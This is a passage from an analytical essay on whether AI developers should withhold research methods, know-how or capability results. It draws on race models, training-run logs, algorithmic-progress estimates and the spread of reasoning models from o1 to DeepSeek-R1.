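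I think the warning against copying computer security's publication norms still holds under this test, although the reason depends on the threat. There may be no good defence against impersonation. Software attacks can be defended against, but the defence arrives slowly, which is a reason to give defenders a head start and then publish. Biology may be worse than either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage there and that AI may increase it.

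### Openness and races between developers

A paper can also do harm by changing how developers compete, even if no criminal reads it. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom considered what would happen if developers promptly released their code and published freely about their algorithms and ideas.

He expected more people to use existing techniques in the short term, at little extra cost, and thought this was mostly good. He expected the effect to be small because so much was already public. The effect would presumably be larger now, since the leading companies have stopped publishing most of what he had in mind.

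Over a somewhat longer period, openness affects how much companies invest in research. If competitors can copy an idea at once, its inventor earns less from it. But companies still have reasons to do open research. Copying takes time, so the inventor still gets a head start, and talented researchers prefer employers who let them publish. Bostrom thought that one laboratory choosing to be more open would probably speed up progress, while a rule forcing openness on everyone could speed it up or slow it down.

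His main worry was the period just before someone builds AI that exceeds human abilities. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them will be close to the leader. Suppose a system needs six months of safety work after it is otherwise finished. A developer a year ahead can do the work and stay in front, but one two months ahead has to give up the lead or skip some of the work. A close race also discourages safeguards that make a system slower or less capable. With enough competitors, at least one will probably leave them out.

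Bostrom also saw advantages in openness. It makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. It lets outsiders examine a system's safety, which matters because developers get plenty of objective feedback about what their system can do and much less about whether it is safe. So his answer depended on what developers share:

- He thought sharing safety techniques was clearly good, provided it didn't reveal too much else.
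- He generally welcomed openness about a developer's goals and how it is governed.
- Openness about capabilities would help governments and the public prepare, but might intensify the race.
- Publishing science and code would do less harm while advanced AI was far away, because the information would have spread by the critical period anyway.

A developer could therefore start open and close later, roughly as Sutskever proposed in his 2016 email. But Bostrom pointed out that if a developer can stop being open whenever it likes, others have little reason to trust that it will eventually share the benefits.

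More recent theory strengthens the case for openness about capabilities. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, slower than the firms' top speed. If AI gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Each may hold back voluntarily if it expects the other to start racing as soon as it sees a breach of this restraint.

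But suppose a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys a system, after a lag $L$. The firm can then race unseen and build a lead of $L(1-g)$. If safety advances at half the firms' top speed ($g = 1/2$) and the lag is six months, the lead equals three months of full-speed development. When the risk of disaster is low, the firms race whatever the lag, and when it is high enough, they can hold back at any lag. At intermediate levels of risk, they can hold back only if the lag is short enough.

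The firms in this model hide how capable their systems are, not how they built them. A developer could therefore keep its methods secret, as Bostrom's concern about close races suggests, while telling competitors how capable its systems are. Pachocki did something like this when he published OpenAI's loss figures. The model is very simplified, with only two firms and no development costs. Fudenberg and Koh don't claim to know which range of risk the real industry is in.

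### Why people with the same values disagree

The Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI, a 2018 statement of ethical principles, calls for restricting publication when misuse is likely and would endanger public health or safety. It also says that AI research should remain open and accessible to everyone. Someone can support both principles and still not know what to do with a particular paper. Whittlestone and Ovadya thought that most disputes about publication come from factual disagreements, though some people value openness for its own sake.

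People can disagree about withholding a result because they have different beliefs about the risks, whether restrictions work, and what the field will need later. For example, two researchers who both want to prevent fraud might disagree about whether to publish a method for copying voices. One might worry mainly about criminals, and the other about a few rich companies controlling the technology. One might think a six-month delay would let banks change how they identify customers, while the other expects someone to reproduce the method within weeks. Even if they agreed that withholding this paper wouldn't prevent fraud, one might still want to withhold it so that the field gets practice before something more dangerous comes along.

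People who work on AI safety disagree about when withholding a result reduces harm. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) observed that many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create human-level AI. People with that fear may oppose secrecy even if they accept that published research will help some criminals.

Forecasts of future systems are hard to check in advance, although developments since GPT-2 favour those who wanted early practice at withholding results. It is easier to study whether restrictions work, because researchers can measure how long others take to copy a result and trace how it becomes public.

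### The input that arrives last

Secrecy about a method may not delay anyone if they are waiting for something else. A simple model shows why. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers, and it assumes that an actor acquires its inputs in parallel. The actor needs a method, enough compute, and the know-how (engineering detail) to make the method work, and it succeeds when the last of these arrives. If they take $T_m$, $T_c$ and $T_k$ months, the delay caused by secrecy is

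$$\text{delay} = \max(T_m', T_c', T_k') - \max(T_m, T_c, T_k)$$

where the marked times are those with secrecy.

| What the developer hides | Method arrives (months) | Compute arrives | Know-how arrives | Success with secrecy | Success without secrecy | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | 10 instead of 1 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Method, from an actor short of compute | 10 instead of 1 | 18 | 4 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
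| Know-how | 1 | 3 | 12 instead of 4 | 12 | 4 | 8 |

Withholding a method delays an actor only if the method becomes the last input the actor obtains. For example, if an actor gets the method in month ten instead of month one, but wouldn't have the necessary know-how until month four anyway, secrecy delays success by six months rather than nine. If the actor also has to wait 18 months for compute, secrecy causes no delay.

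If the developer hides both the method and the know-how, the delay is still eight months, so keeping the method secret adds no delay unless the know-how leaks. If an employee takes the know-how to a competitor, the hidden method becomes the last input again and the delay is six months.

The length of the delay depends a good deal on the assumption that inputs arrive in parallel. Engineers can't practise a method they have never heard of. If the four months of learning begin only when the method arrives, the actor with early compute succeeds after 14 months with secrecy and after five without it, so the delay is the full nine months. Commey makes the same distinction, taking the longest time for tasks done in parallel and adding the times for tasks done in sequence. Real projects fall between these two cases, because general engineering experience carries over to a new method but some of the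 skill is specific to it.

The amount of compute an actor needs also depends partly on the method, so hiding a method that reduces this amount delays even an actor that is short of compute. Suppose an actor needs 18 months to get enough compute for the older public method, and a new method halves the amount needed and shortens the wait to nine months. The actor finishes in nine months if the developer publishes the new method, and in 18 if the developer hides it and the actor never discovers it.

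### Who gets delayed?

Withholding a result also delays people who would have used it for protection. Commey models this problem for a laboratory that already has a dual-use AI model and must decide who gets it. The laboratory can control access itself, give selected defenders early access before releasing the weights, release the weights immediately with safeguards, or release them with few restrictions.

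The people affected are sophisticated adversaries such as states and organised criminals, opportunistic attackers, and a large, scattered population of defenders. If the laboratory restricts access, sophisticated adversaries and defenders look for a substitute, perhaps by stealing the weights or using a competitor's model. Each of these two groups has a constant chance per year, $\lambda$, of finding one. In the base case, sophisticated adversaries take 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and defenders take 1.43. Commey assumes that the groups search independently, that a substitute is either adequate or not, and that sophisticated adversaries can remove any safeguards from released weights.

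Releasing the model adds an expected capability of

$$q\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

to a group by time $t$. Here $q$ is how useful the model is to the group, and $e^{-\lambda t}$ is the chance that the group would still have had no substitute. After one year in the base case, if the model is equally useful to both (with $q=1$), release adds about 0.39 to adversaries and 0.50 to defenders. Defenders gain more because they were less likely to have found something else. The result reverses if defenders have the better alternatives. In one of Commey's examples, release adds 0.82 to adversaries and 0.22 to defenders. Opportunistic attackers usually have few alternatives, so release gives them nearly the full benefit.

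A head start for defenders may also achieve less than its length suggests. It works if their protection is running before adversaries find a substitute for the withheld result and before the public release. If defenders take two years on average and adversaries three months, a one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time. Extending it would barely help, because even an unlimited head start would succeed at most one time in nine.

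Commey then adds up the benefits and harms of each policy, counting the inability to recall released weights as a harm. In the base case, a head start of 1.72 years followed by release is best, slightly ahead of immediate release with safeguards and well ahead of permanent control. Across 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, immediate release with safeguards was best in 44% of cases, a head start in 31%, permanent control in 18% and release with few restrictions in 7%. These percentages are not probabilities, and they depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Permanent control was best in 8% of cases with narrower ranges and in 32% with wider ones. Commey chose the values for illustration, and nobody has measured how long adversaries or defenders take to find substitutes.

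The comparison between attackers and defenders also applies well to research. Both can rediscover a method, steal it or learn it from someone else's paper, and a developer can't recall a paper any more than it can recall a set of weights. The percentages don't apply, because few of the opportunistic attackers who could run released weights could train a large model from a paper, and because a paper has no built-in safeguards. Commey's calculation also starts with a finished model, so it leaves out the effect on competitors still building theirs, which was Bostrom's main worry. For research, I would give more weight to that competition and less to casual misuse.

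### Three imagined papers

Suppose a frontier developer finds a principle, explainable in three sentences, that gives the same results with a tenth of the compute. A fraudster couldn't do much with it because they would still lack the compute and engineers to train a large model. A rival laboratory has both, so the idea is probably the only thing it lacks. Defenders gain little protection from the idea, because training models more efficiently doesn't reveal how to stop their misuse.

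The main argument for withholding this paper is that secrecy would preserve the developer's lead in the race, giving it the option of pausing for safety work. That reduces harm only if the developer does pause and competitors don't soon find the same three sentences themselves. Even if they don't, they may learn from the developer's results that a large saving is possible. Publication would also gradually help weaker groups by bringing large training runs within their budgets, so the claim that only rivals could use the result would hold for a while at most.

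The second paper gives a training recipe for a principle that is already public and notes which shortcuts failed. The leading laboratories have their own recipes but would gain some useful improvements. Companies or states with plenty of compute but little experience of large training runs would gain the most. They are in the Goldilocks zone, and know-how may be the last input they lack, as in the example with an eight-month delay.

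Like the centrifuge blueprint, the recipe offers defenders little direct help, although independent researchers could use it to study how training makes models unsafe. It seems to me the strongest case for withholding if the aim is to slow down well-funded newcomers. The delay depends on how long they take to work out the recipe themselves, which researchers can estimate from past replications. Withholding it makes no difference to criminals who lack the computing power to use it.

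The third paper describes a safety method that trains a model to check its plans for harmful consequences before acting. The model also becomes better at long tasks because it catches its other mistakes. Other developers are both competitors and defenders, since they need the method to make their own systems safer. Withholding it might slow their progress, but it would also leave them deploying systems without the safeguard. Bostrom favoured sharing safety techniques if they didn't reveal too much else, but sharing this one would also show developers how to make models better at long tasks.

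A developer has options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Whittlestone and Ovadya distinguish what researchers release, when they release it and to whom. The developer could publish the safety results at once, share the full method with other laboratories that agree to use it, and publish the rest later. Commey's analysis of head starts suggests judging this approach by how soon those laboratories start using the safeguard, because a long embargo doesn't help if they don't use it.

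The developer should also consider what others will build from the paper. Critics of OpenAI's caution said that GPT-2's text was too hard to steer for use in a disinformation campaign, but Shevlane and Dafoe noted that later models were already becoming easier to steer. A small gain on long tasks today might likewise become a large one after a few improvements.

I would still lean towards publishing the third paper unless the capability gain is large and competitors are unlikely to find it on their own. Competitors have strong commercial reasons to look for better performance and weaker ones to look for the safeguard, so if the developer stays silent, they may well find the capability gain without the safeguard.

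## Is engineering know-how the bottleneck?

In 2021, a team at Meta tried to copy GPT-3, largely following the settings in OpenAI's paper. The team had experienced engineers and 992 A100 GPUs, then Nvidia's leading processors for training AI. The run still broke down so often that engineers took turns on call to keep it running. If a rich company struggled this much with published instructions, a newcomer who knows only the general principle should struggle far more. This is the best argument that know-how is the bottleneck, and it is a strong one for 2021.

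### What goes wrong in a training run

Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) describe in *OPT* how they trained Meta's copy, OPT-175B. Over two months, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts. Each time, engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last saved copy of the model. They removed more than 100 machines, and from that number they estimated that the software had also restarted the job automatically at least 70 times.

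Training was also unstable. At times the loss diverged, rising when it should have fallen, and the team had to restart from an earlier checkpoint with a lower learning rate. Picking the checkpoint took judgement. The model's weights were 16-bit numbers, which cannot represent very small values, so the software multiplied the loss by a scaling factor that it adjusted during training. The engineers noticed that when the loss diverged, this factor also crashed towards zero and the signals in the model's last layer grew sharply. They therefore looked for a checkpoint where the factor was still at least 1 and after which those signals would shrink.

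Other repairs were closer to guesswork. The team replaced the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights) with a simpler one, then switched back when progress stalled. It also moved to a newer version of its training software partway through, which helped. The GPT-3 paper gives a learning-rate schedule but no advice on when to abandon it.

Meta published the 114-page day-to-day logbook of the team that trained OPT-175B. Its paper, *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, cites the Partnership on AI's publication guidelines as a reason for doing so. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of Spanish language models, notes that developers rarely release complete logbooks.

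By 2024 Meta's hardware was failing more often, but the failures disrupted training less. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days of training a model with 405 billion weights on about 16,000 newer GPUs. Training stopped unexpectedly 419 times, about once every three hours, and another 47 times for maintenance and other planned changes. GPU faults caused 268 of the unexpected stops and software bugs caused 54. (Meta's text gives the GPU share as 58.7%, but its counts give 64%.) The GPUs work in step, so one failure can force the whole job to restart, but staff had to do significant manual work only three times because software handled the rest.

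Some of Meta's problems would be hard to foresee for anyone who hadn't run such a cluster. Midday heat slowed training by 1% to 2%. When tens of thousands of GPUs paused or resumed together, the data centre's power draw changed suddenly by tens of megawatts. A GPU that slowed down without crashing was hard to find and could hold up thousands of others.

The table compares Meta's two runs with figures for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, from *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). The uptime figure for OPT-175B is an outsider's estimate from *OPT-175B*, a page of notes on the run.

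| Training | GPUs | Period | Failures | Time spent on useful training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, OPT-175B | 992 | About two months | At least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones | 52–59% |
| Meta, Llama 3 405B | About 16,000 | 54 days | 419 unexpected stops | Over 90% |
| ByteDance, with its ByteRobust system | 9,600 | Three months | 38,236 explicit and 5,948 implicit failures | 97% |

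The sources count failures differently, so only the last column is even roughly comparable. It suggests that within about three years the best companies turned much of their tacit knowledge into software, which is easier to copy. Others were slower. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) found that developers usually still took turns on call and restarted failed jobs by hand, because the available tools could not restart them automatically.

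### Why small experiments mislead

Developers also have to decide which ideas to include in an expensive training run, and they test most ideas on small models because that is cheap. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites industry practitioners who say many ideas that do well in small experiments scale poorly.

A little algebra shows how this can happen. Leave aside the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, and suppose an old method reaches a loss of $A_1C^{-k_1}$ with training compute $C$, while a new one reaches $A_2C^{-k_2}$. The compute-equivalent gain $f$ is the factor by which the new method cuts the compute needed to match the old one. Setting the two losses equal gives

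$$f(C) = \left(\frac{A_1}{A_2}\right)^{1/k_2} C^{\,1-k_1/k_2}$$

If the exponents are the same, $C$ drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. If they differ, the method that does better in a small test can do worse in a large run. In an invented example where $k_1/k_2$ is 0.8, a new method that needs twice the old one's compute in a small test needs only about an eighth of the old one's compute in a run a million times larger. If the ratio is 1.2, a new method that needs half the old one's compute in the small test needs about eight times the old one's compute in the larger run.

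Something like this happened with the advice on how large to make a model. OpenAI researchers concluded in 2020 that developers should spend most of their extra compute on more weights and relatively little on more text. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected this in 2022, finding that weights and text should grow together. Later work traced the error partly to the small models in the OpenAI experiments and partly to how the researchers had counted the weights and scheduled the learning rate. The two rules give similar results for small models, but following the wrong one wastes more compute as scale increases.

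Large training runs can also fail outright. The optimizer Muon had worked well on smaller models, but when the Chinese company Moonshot AI scaled it up for its model Kimi K2, some values in the attention layers (the parts of a transformer that relate tokens to one another) grew out of control. Moonshot described the problem and its fix in a 2025 technical report.

The best choice of data can also change with model size. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, argue that strict filtering helps small models, which have little capacity to spare, but may hurt large ones. A large model would have to repeat the filtered text dozens of times, which works less well than training on a bigger, messier dataset.

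A company that has tested a hundred published ideas at full scale knows which ones to ignore, and its competitors can't learn that from the papers. This knowledge seems to be the most valuable engineering detail a frontier developer has. But a list of the failed ideas could fit on a page, so it would protect a lead only as long as nobody passed it on.

### How GPT-3 spread

Ben Cottier tried to measure how much know-how matters by studying models that imitated GPT-3. His study for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, took about 500 hours, mostly in 2022, and covers nine models, including GPT-3. He used public documents and answers from about 30 people, about 17 of whom had experience developing large language models. He defined a model as GPT-3-like if it predicted text, used all its weights for every token, and took at least $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations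 to train. Seven of the nine models met this definition.

DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3, but did not announce it for another year. OPT-175B, the first successful replication of GPT-3, took 23 months and scored about 2% lower than the original on average. EleutherAI, a volunteer group, also tried to replicate GPT-3 but reached only 20 billion weights. Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model from those two years came from a company that did machine-learning research and had more than $10 million, or from a partnership with such a company.

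Cottier judged that a lack of compute held imitators back the most, followed by a lack of expertise. Data and algorithmic ideas mattered less, because data was cheap and most of the ideas were public. He estimated that compute for the whole GPT-3 project, including trial runs, cost $49 million, while compute for OPT-175B cost $6 million. Better GPUs accounted for much of the difference. On average, compute cost about 16 times as much as salaries. Cottier warned that salaries understate the difficulty of getting expertise, because few people had the skills, however much an employer was willing to pay.

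His estimates imply that in 2022, about $8 million more for compute could have replaced most of the know-how. A group with about $2 million would have needed people and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had. With about $10 million, it could have afforded more failed attempts, and four people with two years' combined experience training billion-parameter models would have been enough. Both budgets are uncertain by a factor of three or more, and today's frontier runs are so much larger that learning from failed attempts would cost far more.

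DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computers. According to Cottier, they were missing the insight that models like GPT-3 would be so useful and would improve so predictably with size. In a companion post, *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, he guesses that knowing about GPT-3 sped up their work by six months, with a range of one to 18 months. So the bottleneck for the strongest laboratories was this insight and proof that it was right, while the next tier was short of compute and skill.

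Cottier also put rough numbers on published details:

- A full list of GPT-3's settings saved an imitator about 8% of its compute, with a range of 1% to 20%.
- Copying the settings, instead of searching for its own, saved EleutherAI about a month.
- A shortage of open training code cost EleutherAI about two months and Meta about two weeks.

The shortage of code did not last. OpenAI never released the software that trained GPT-3, so Nvidia's engineers worked out their own methods and published them in a package called Megatron-LM. Meta, EleutherAI and others then built on it. Aaron Gokaslan, who had helped replicate GPT-2, said that with Megatron-LM and enough money a high-school student could train a similar model. Cottier calls this a diffusion cascade, in which other groups publish tools and partial results that gradually fill the gaps the first developer left.

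Cottier's 8% figure estimates the benefit of one more list when developers already share nearly everything. The developers of all nine models published their architectures, training processes and settings. He had no case of a developer trying to match a model whose architecture and training details were secret, which has been the usual situation since GPT-4.

### Cheap to invent, costly to prove

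*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) offers evidence that much of the know-how comes from outside the largest laboratories, which would make it harder to protect. Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models with unusually full documentation. For each one, he added up the operations used in all the experiments in the paper that introduced it and noted the hardware.

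About half of the 36 innovations needed no more computing power than eight of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, which fit in a single server, and about half needed no more total operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. The experiments in the original transformer paper took roughly $4 \times 10^{19}$ operations on one machine with eight older GPUs. Nine of the innovations took almost no operations because they computed an identical result faster, so nobody had to train a model to check them. Some of these nine still needed a lot of hardware. The developers of ZeRO, a method for dividing a model's training data structures among many GPUs, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

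These figures cover successful experiments in published papers. Barnett notes that he could not count failed attempts, later tests at larger scale, or the work of closed laboratories such as OpenAI. Among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of computing, the number of operations required grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, the typical innovation of 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s.

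Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, studied how much compute individual innovations save. In ablations, they changed one component of a model at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. In small models, most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped. A small modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM, the kind of network that language models used before the transformer, but multiplying the separate savings would have predicted 21.7 times less.

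They then trained models of different sizes to see whether the gains grew. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as they set a more demanding target for the loss. The smaller improvements to the transformer since 2017 showed almost no such growth. Extending these trends to the computing budgets of 2023 gave the following breakdown:

| Change | Estimated saving in compute by 2023 |
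|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352-fold |
| Balancing weights and text as Hoffmann and colleagues advised | 3.7-fold |
| All the other changes counted | 2.6-fold |
| Total | About 3,360-fold |

The top two rows make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts equally. These figures are extrapolated very far from the experiments, whose largest model had 29 million weights, about a fiftieth of the full GPT-2, so a small error in an exponent changes the result a lot. Gundlach and colleagues also admit that better settings might have narrowed the gap. They found it nearly impossible to train a transformer at scale with a simple optimizer, even though other researchers had made it work almost as well as the standard one, which is a good example of tacit knowledge.

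The transformer fits both Barnett's finding, which seems to favour small groups, and Gundlach and colleagues' finding, which seems to favour large ones. A few researchers invented it with eight GPUs, but it gave the largest gain anyone has measured, and only companies with enormous computers could get that gain. Barnett counts each innovation once and asks how much compute its first paper used, while Gundlach and colleagues weight each one by the compute it saves in a big run. A university group can therefore discover a principle that a frontier developer is hiding, but may not be able to tell that it matters. The developer has more reason to fear another company that can afford to test the idea properly than to fear the university.

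### How much progress could secrecy cover?

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, compares three estimates of how fast better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result, which imply savings of roughly three- to fourfold a year. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that relaxing some assumptions can change certain estimates by close to a factor of ten, and Patel and Han cite one recent estimate of threefold with a range from 1.5 to 64.

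If the threefold estimate is right and a developer hides everything it learned in the past year, a competitor using last year's methods would need three times as much compute to keep up. The training budgets of notable models have been growing about 4.1-fold a year, so about nine months of ordinary growth in those budgets would cover the difference. This fits what Mertens and colleagues found about the importance of compute at the frontier. A company that cannot raise the money for the extra compute, however, might be unable to keep up.

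Engineering detail accounts for only part of this progress, and how much depends on the starting point. Counting from 2012, Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain they can explain to two principles, both published by Google's researchers and each explainable in a sentence. An earlier study put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold, 6.5 times more than Gundlach and colleagues could explain. Even if that entire shortfall and all the smaller changes were engineering detail, they would make up about 28% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

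The transformer is already public, so progress since then is more relevant to a newcomer today. Patel and Han took the leading public model recipe and the leading public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. Better data cut the compute needed 12-fold and better model recipes cut it 3.7-fold, so data accounts for about two-thirds of the two gains on a logarithmic scale. (Both together cut it only about 15-fold, so the gains overlap here as well.) The data improved through wider scraping of the web and smarter filtering, which are clearly engineering know-how. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) had already argued that most of the gains came from data, though it also reported signs that new architectures and optimizers were starting to matter more.

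The 2025 transparency index showed that the leading companies disclose almost nothing about their data. If Patel and Han's result holds for large models, these companies are keeping the right thing secret. It may not hold, because Patel and Han note that filtering has drawbacks. They also think new model designs were valuable mainly because they made larger runs possible, which a measure of efficiency doesn't capture.

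Both studies rely on public methods, so they measure only the progress that laboratories failed to keep secret or never tried to. They also leave out reinforcement learning, although Patel and Han attribute much of the last two years' progress to it.

### The engineering detail that developers publish

However, a lot of engineering detail is now public. In October 2025 Hugging Face published *The Smol Training Playbook*, a book-length guide based on training a model with three billion weights. It covers how to choose an architecture, run ablations and mix data, and it openly describes the team's mistakes. After a trillion tokens, the model was doing worse than a smaller predecessor had at the same stage. The team traced this to a bug in how it had divided the model among GPUs, several of which had started from the same random numbers, and restarted training from scratch. Tests and debugging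 used about 161,000 GPU-hours, compared with 276,000 for the final run.

Fully open projects go further and release the data, code and checkpoints along with the finished weights. *LLM360 K2* (2025) does this for a model with 65 billion weights and lists the hardware failures during training, which occurred almost every week. The team trained on 480 GPUs and kept four spare machines to replace broken ones. The Allen Institute for AI has released several generations of its OLMo models in the same way. For OLMo 2, it also published the best settings at a range of small model sizes, so others can see how the settings should change with scale.

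Among companies near the frontier, Chinese ones have published the most. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model explains the architecture, the low-precision arithmetic and the method for keeping GPUs busy while they exchange data, and says that the company never had to roll back the training run. DeepSeek's report on R1, its reasoning model, includes a section on two approaches that did not work, which is information that papers usually leave out.

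These reports have gaps in roughly the same places. DeepSeek describes its training data only in general terms, and its widely quoted cost of $5.6 million for V3 excludes the earlier research and test runs. Meta gives Llama 3's learning-rate schedule to the step, but about its changes to the data mix during training it says only that it added more mathematics, more non-English text and more recent web pages, and removed data that turned out to be poor. The projects that publish everything are much smaller than those at the frontier. LLM360 had 480 GPUs and Meta about 16,000, and some failures appear only on the larger cluster.

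A well-funded company starting now could avoid most of what went wrong with OPT-175B by reading published accounts. It would still have to collect and filter its own data, find out which ideas fail at the largest scale, and learn to run a cluster bigger than any that the open projects have described. It could also hire people who have done this work before. Know-how is a real obstacle, but for such a company it mostly means delay and added expense.

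### Can coding agents replace the team?

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision, could shorten that time further. In March 2026 Karpathy left one running for about two days to tune the training recipe for nanochat, his small open chat model. It tried hundreds of changes and kept about 20, which also worked on a larger version of the model. They cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%, even though Karpathy had already tuned the code by hand.

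Agents may be especially good at improving training data. Patel and Han report a remark by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that many past improvements in training data look like ones an automated researcher could find by testing. It would try a filter, train a model, check the score and try another filter. If so, the part of the recipe that companies guard most closely is also among the easiest for an agent to rediscover, provided it has the GPUs to run the tests.

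Karpathy's experiment provides little evidence about the largest training runs. The agent could make hundreds of attempts because each took minutes. Nobody can practise like that on a cluster of 16,000 GPUs, and a method that helps only at great scale would look useless in a five-minute test. An agent could learn how such clusters fail from their logs, but those mostly belong to a handful of companies. Scher notes that frontier companies are trying to automate their own engineers' work, that people still matter in the process, and that nobody has publicly established how far a shortage of compute limits frontier research.

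If agents come to supply most of the know-how, compute will more often be the bottleneck, and hiding a recipe will delay fewer people. Frontier developers would still have an advantage if they kept their best agents for themselves. But a company that rented out an agent able to reconstruct its recipe would protect very little by withholding the recipe. Scher's list of ways to enforce a halt on AI research includes preventing the spread of algorithms, data, and AI systems that can do such research.

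## How long does a method stay secret once it is known to work?

Research teams give up on ideas that keep failing, and they often can't tell whether the idea or their attempt was at fault. Suppose a team thinks a method has a 50% chance of being workable, and that any one attempt at a workable method has a 70% chance of failing because of bugs or poor settings. After three failures, the team should put the chance that the method is workable at about 26%, and by then many managers would have cancelled the project. If a competitor announces that it has made the same method work, that chance rises to 100% and the team goes back to looking for the mistake in its own attempts.

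An existence proof probably helps rivals most by ending this kind of doubt. It also helps them get funding, because a manager can point to a product that customers already pay for. How much it narrows their search depends on what the announcement reveals. A competitor who learns only that a model is good at mathematics can rule out very little, but one who learns that its developer used reinforcement learning to make it think for longer can rule out most of what they might otherwise have tried.

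### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1

Reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps (a chain of thought) before answering, are the best-documented case. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. The company said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to think productively, and that accuracy kept rising with both more training and more time to think. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, the unfinished full version of o1 solved 74% of the problems at the first attempt, while GPT-4o, OpenAI's ordinary model at the time, solved 12%.

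OpenAI had therefore shown that the method worked and disclosed much of the principle behind it. It withheld the details, including the learning algorithm, the practice problems and the way it scored answers, and its charts of the gains had no numbers on the compute axis. It also showed users a summary instead of the full chain of thought, partly to protect its competitive advantage, and sent warnings to people who tried to get the model to reveal the original. But the announcement included several complete chains of thought, in which anyone could see the model check its work and change course.

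DeepSeek put a preview of its own reasoning model online 69 days after OpenAI released o1-preview. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview, it released the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, with its weights and a paper on how it was made. R1 solved 79.8% of a set of AIME math problems, and the finished o1 solved 79.2% of the same set.

DeepSeek's core method was simple. The model writes a group of answers to one question, and a program rewards each answer according to whether the final result is right and the layout is correct. An algorithm called GRPO then compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with those of the rest of its group:

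$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If 4 answers out of 16 are right and only correctness counts, each right answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Nobody has to grade the individual steps. DeepSeek trained one version, R1-Zero, using only this method, starting from a pretrained model that had seen no curated examples of reasoning. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its answers grew longer without anyone asking for that. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added stages of training on worked examples, largely to make the reasoning readable.

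The January paper left out most of the settings. DeepSeek supplied many of them in a peer-reviewed version, which *Nature* published on 17 September 2025, a year after o1-preview was released. This version gave the learning rate, the number of answers per question and the limits on answer length, and it described the practice problems. It also put the cost of the reasoning training at $294,000, on top of what the company had spent on V3, the pretrained model.

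The secret of how o1 worked is usually said to have lasted four months, which is right if we count from OpenAI's announcement to the first full public account of a method that does as well. The count could reasonably start earlier, since Reuters reported in November 2023 that an OpenAI project called Q* could solve school mathematics problems, and later linked it to Strawberry, the internal name for the work that became o1. If that link is right, OpenAI had something valuable to itself for about 14 months before DeepSeek's R1 appeared. It is also reasonable to say the secret has never come out, because OpenAI never published o1's recipe and DeepSeek's may be different. In that strict sense it has lasted more than two years, though it is no longer worth much.

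### Copies on small budgets

Several groups with little money made reasoning models within weeks of R1, and one did so shortly before it.

| Project | Date in 2025 | How the team trained the model | Reported cost or computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 (Berkeley) | 10 January | Imitating about 17,000 worked answers from QwQ, a reasoning model by Alibaba | Under $450 |
| TinyZero (Berkeley) | 24 January | Reinforcement learning on a number puzzle, with 3 billion weights | Under $30 |
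| s1 (Stanford and others) | 31 January | Imitating 1,000 worked answers from Google's Gemini | 26 minutes on 16 H100s |
| DeepScaleR (Berkeley) | 10 February | Reinforcement learning on a small model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 | About $4,500 |

These prices show how cheaply a group can reproduce an ability that is already public, not what it costs to find the method. Sky-T1 and s1 learned from the outputs of someone else's reasoning model, and DeepScaleR started from one. TinyZero used reinforcement learning on an ordinary pretrained model, but it learned only one kind of puzzle. All four relied on pretrained models that had cost other companies far more.

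A team at ByteDance and Tsinghua University tried to repeat DeepSeek's reinforcement learning on a larger model, but DeepSeek had left out some of the engineering detail. With plain GRPO the team reached 30% on AIME, while DeepSeek had reported 47% from the same starting model. In March 2025 the team published a system called DAPO, with code and data, that reached 50% after four changes. One of them follows from the formula above. If every answer in a group is right, or every one is wrong, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question, so DAPO drops such groups and draws new ones. The missing detail therefore delayed a capable team by about two months.

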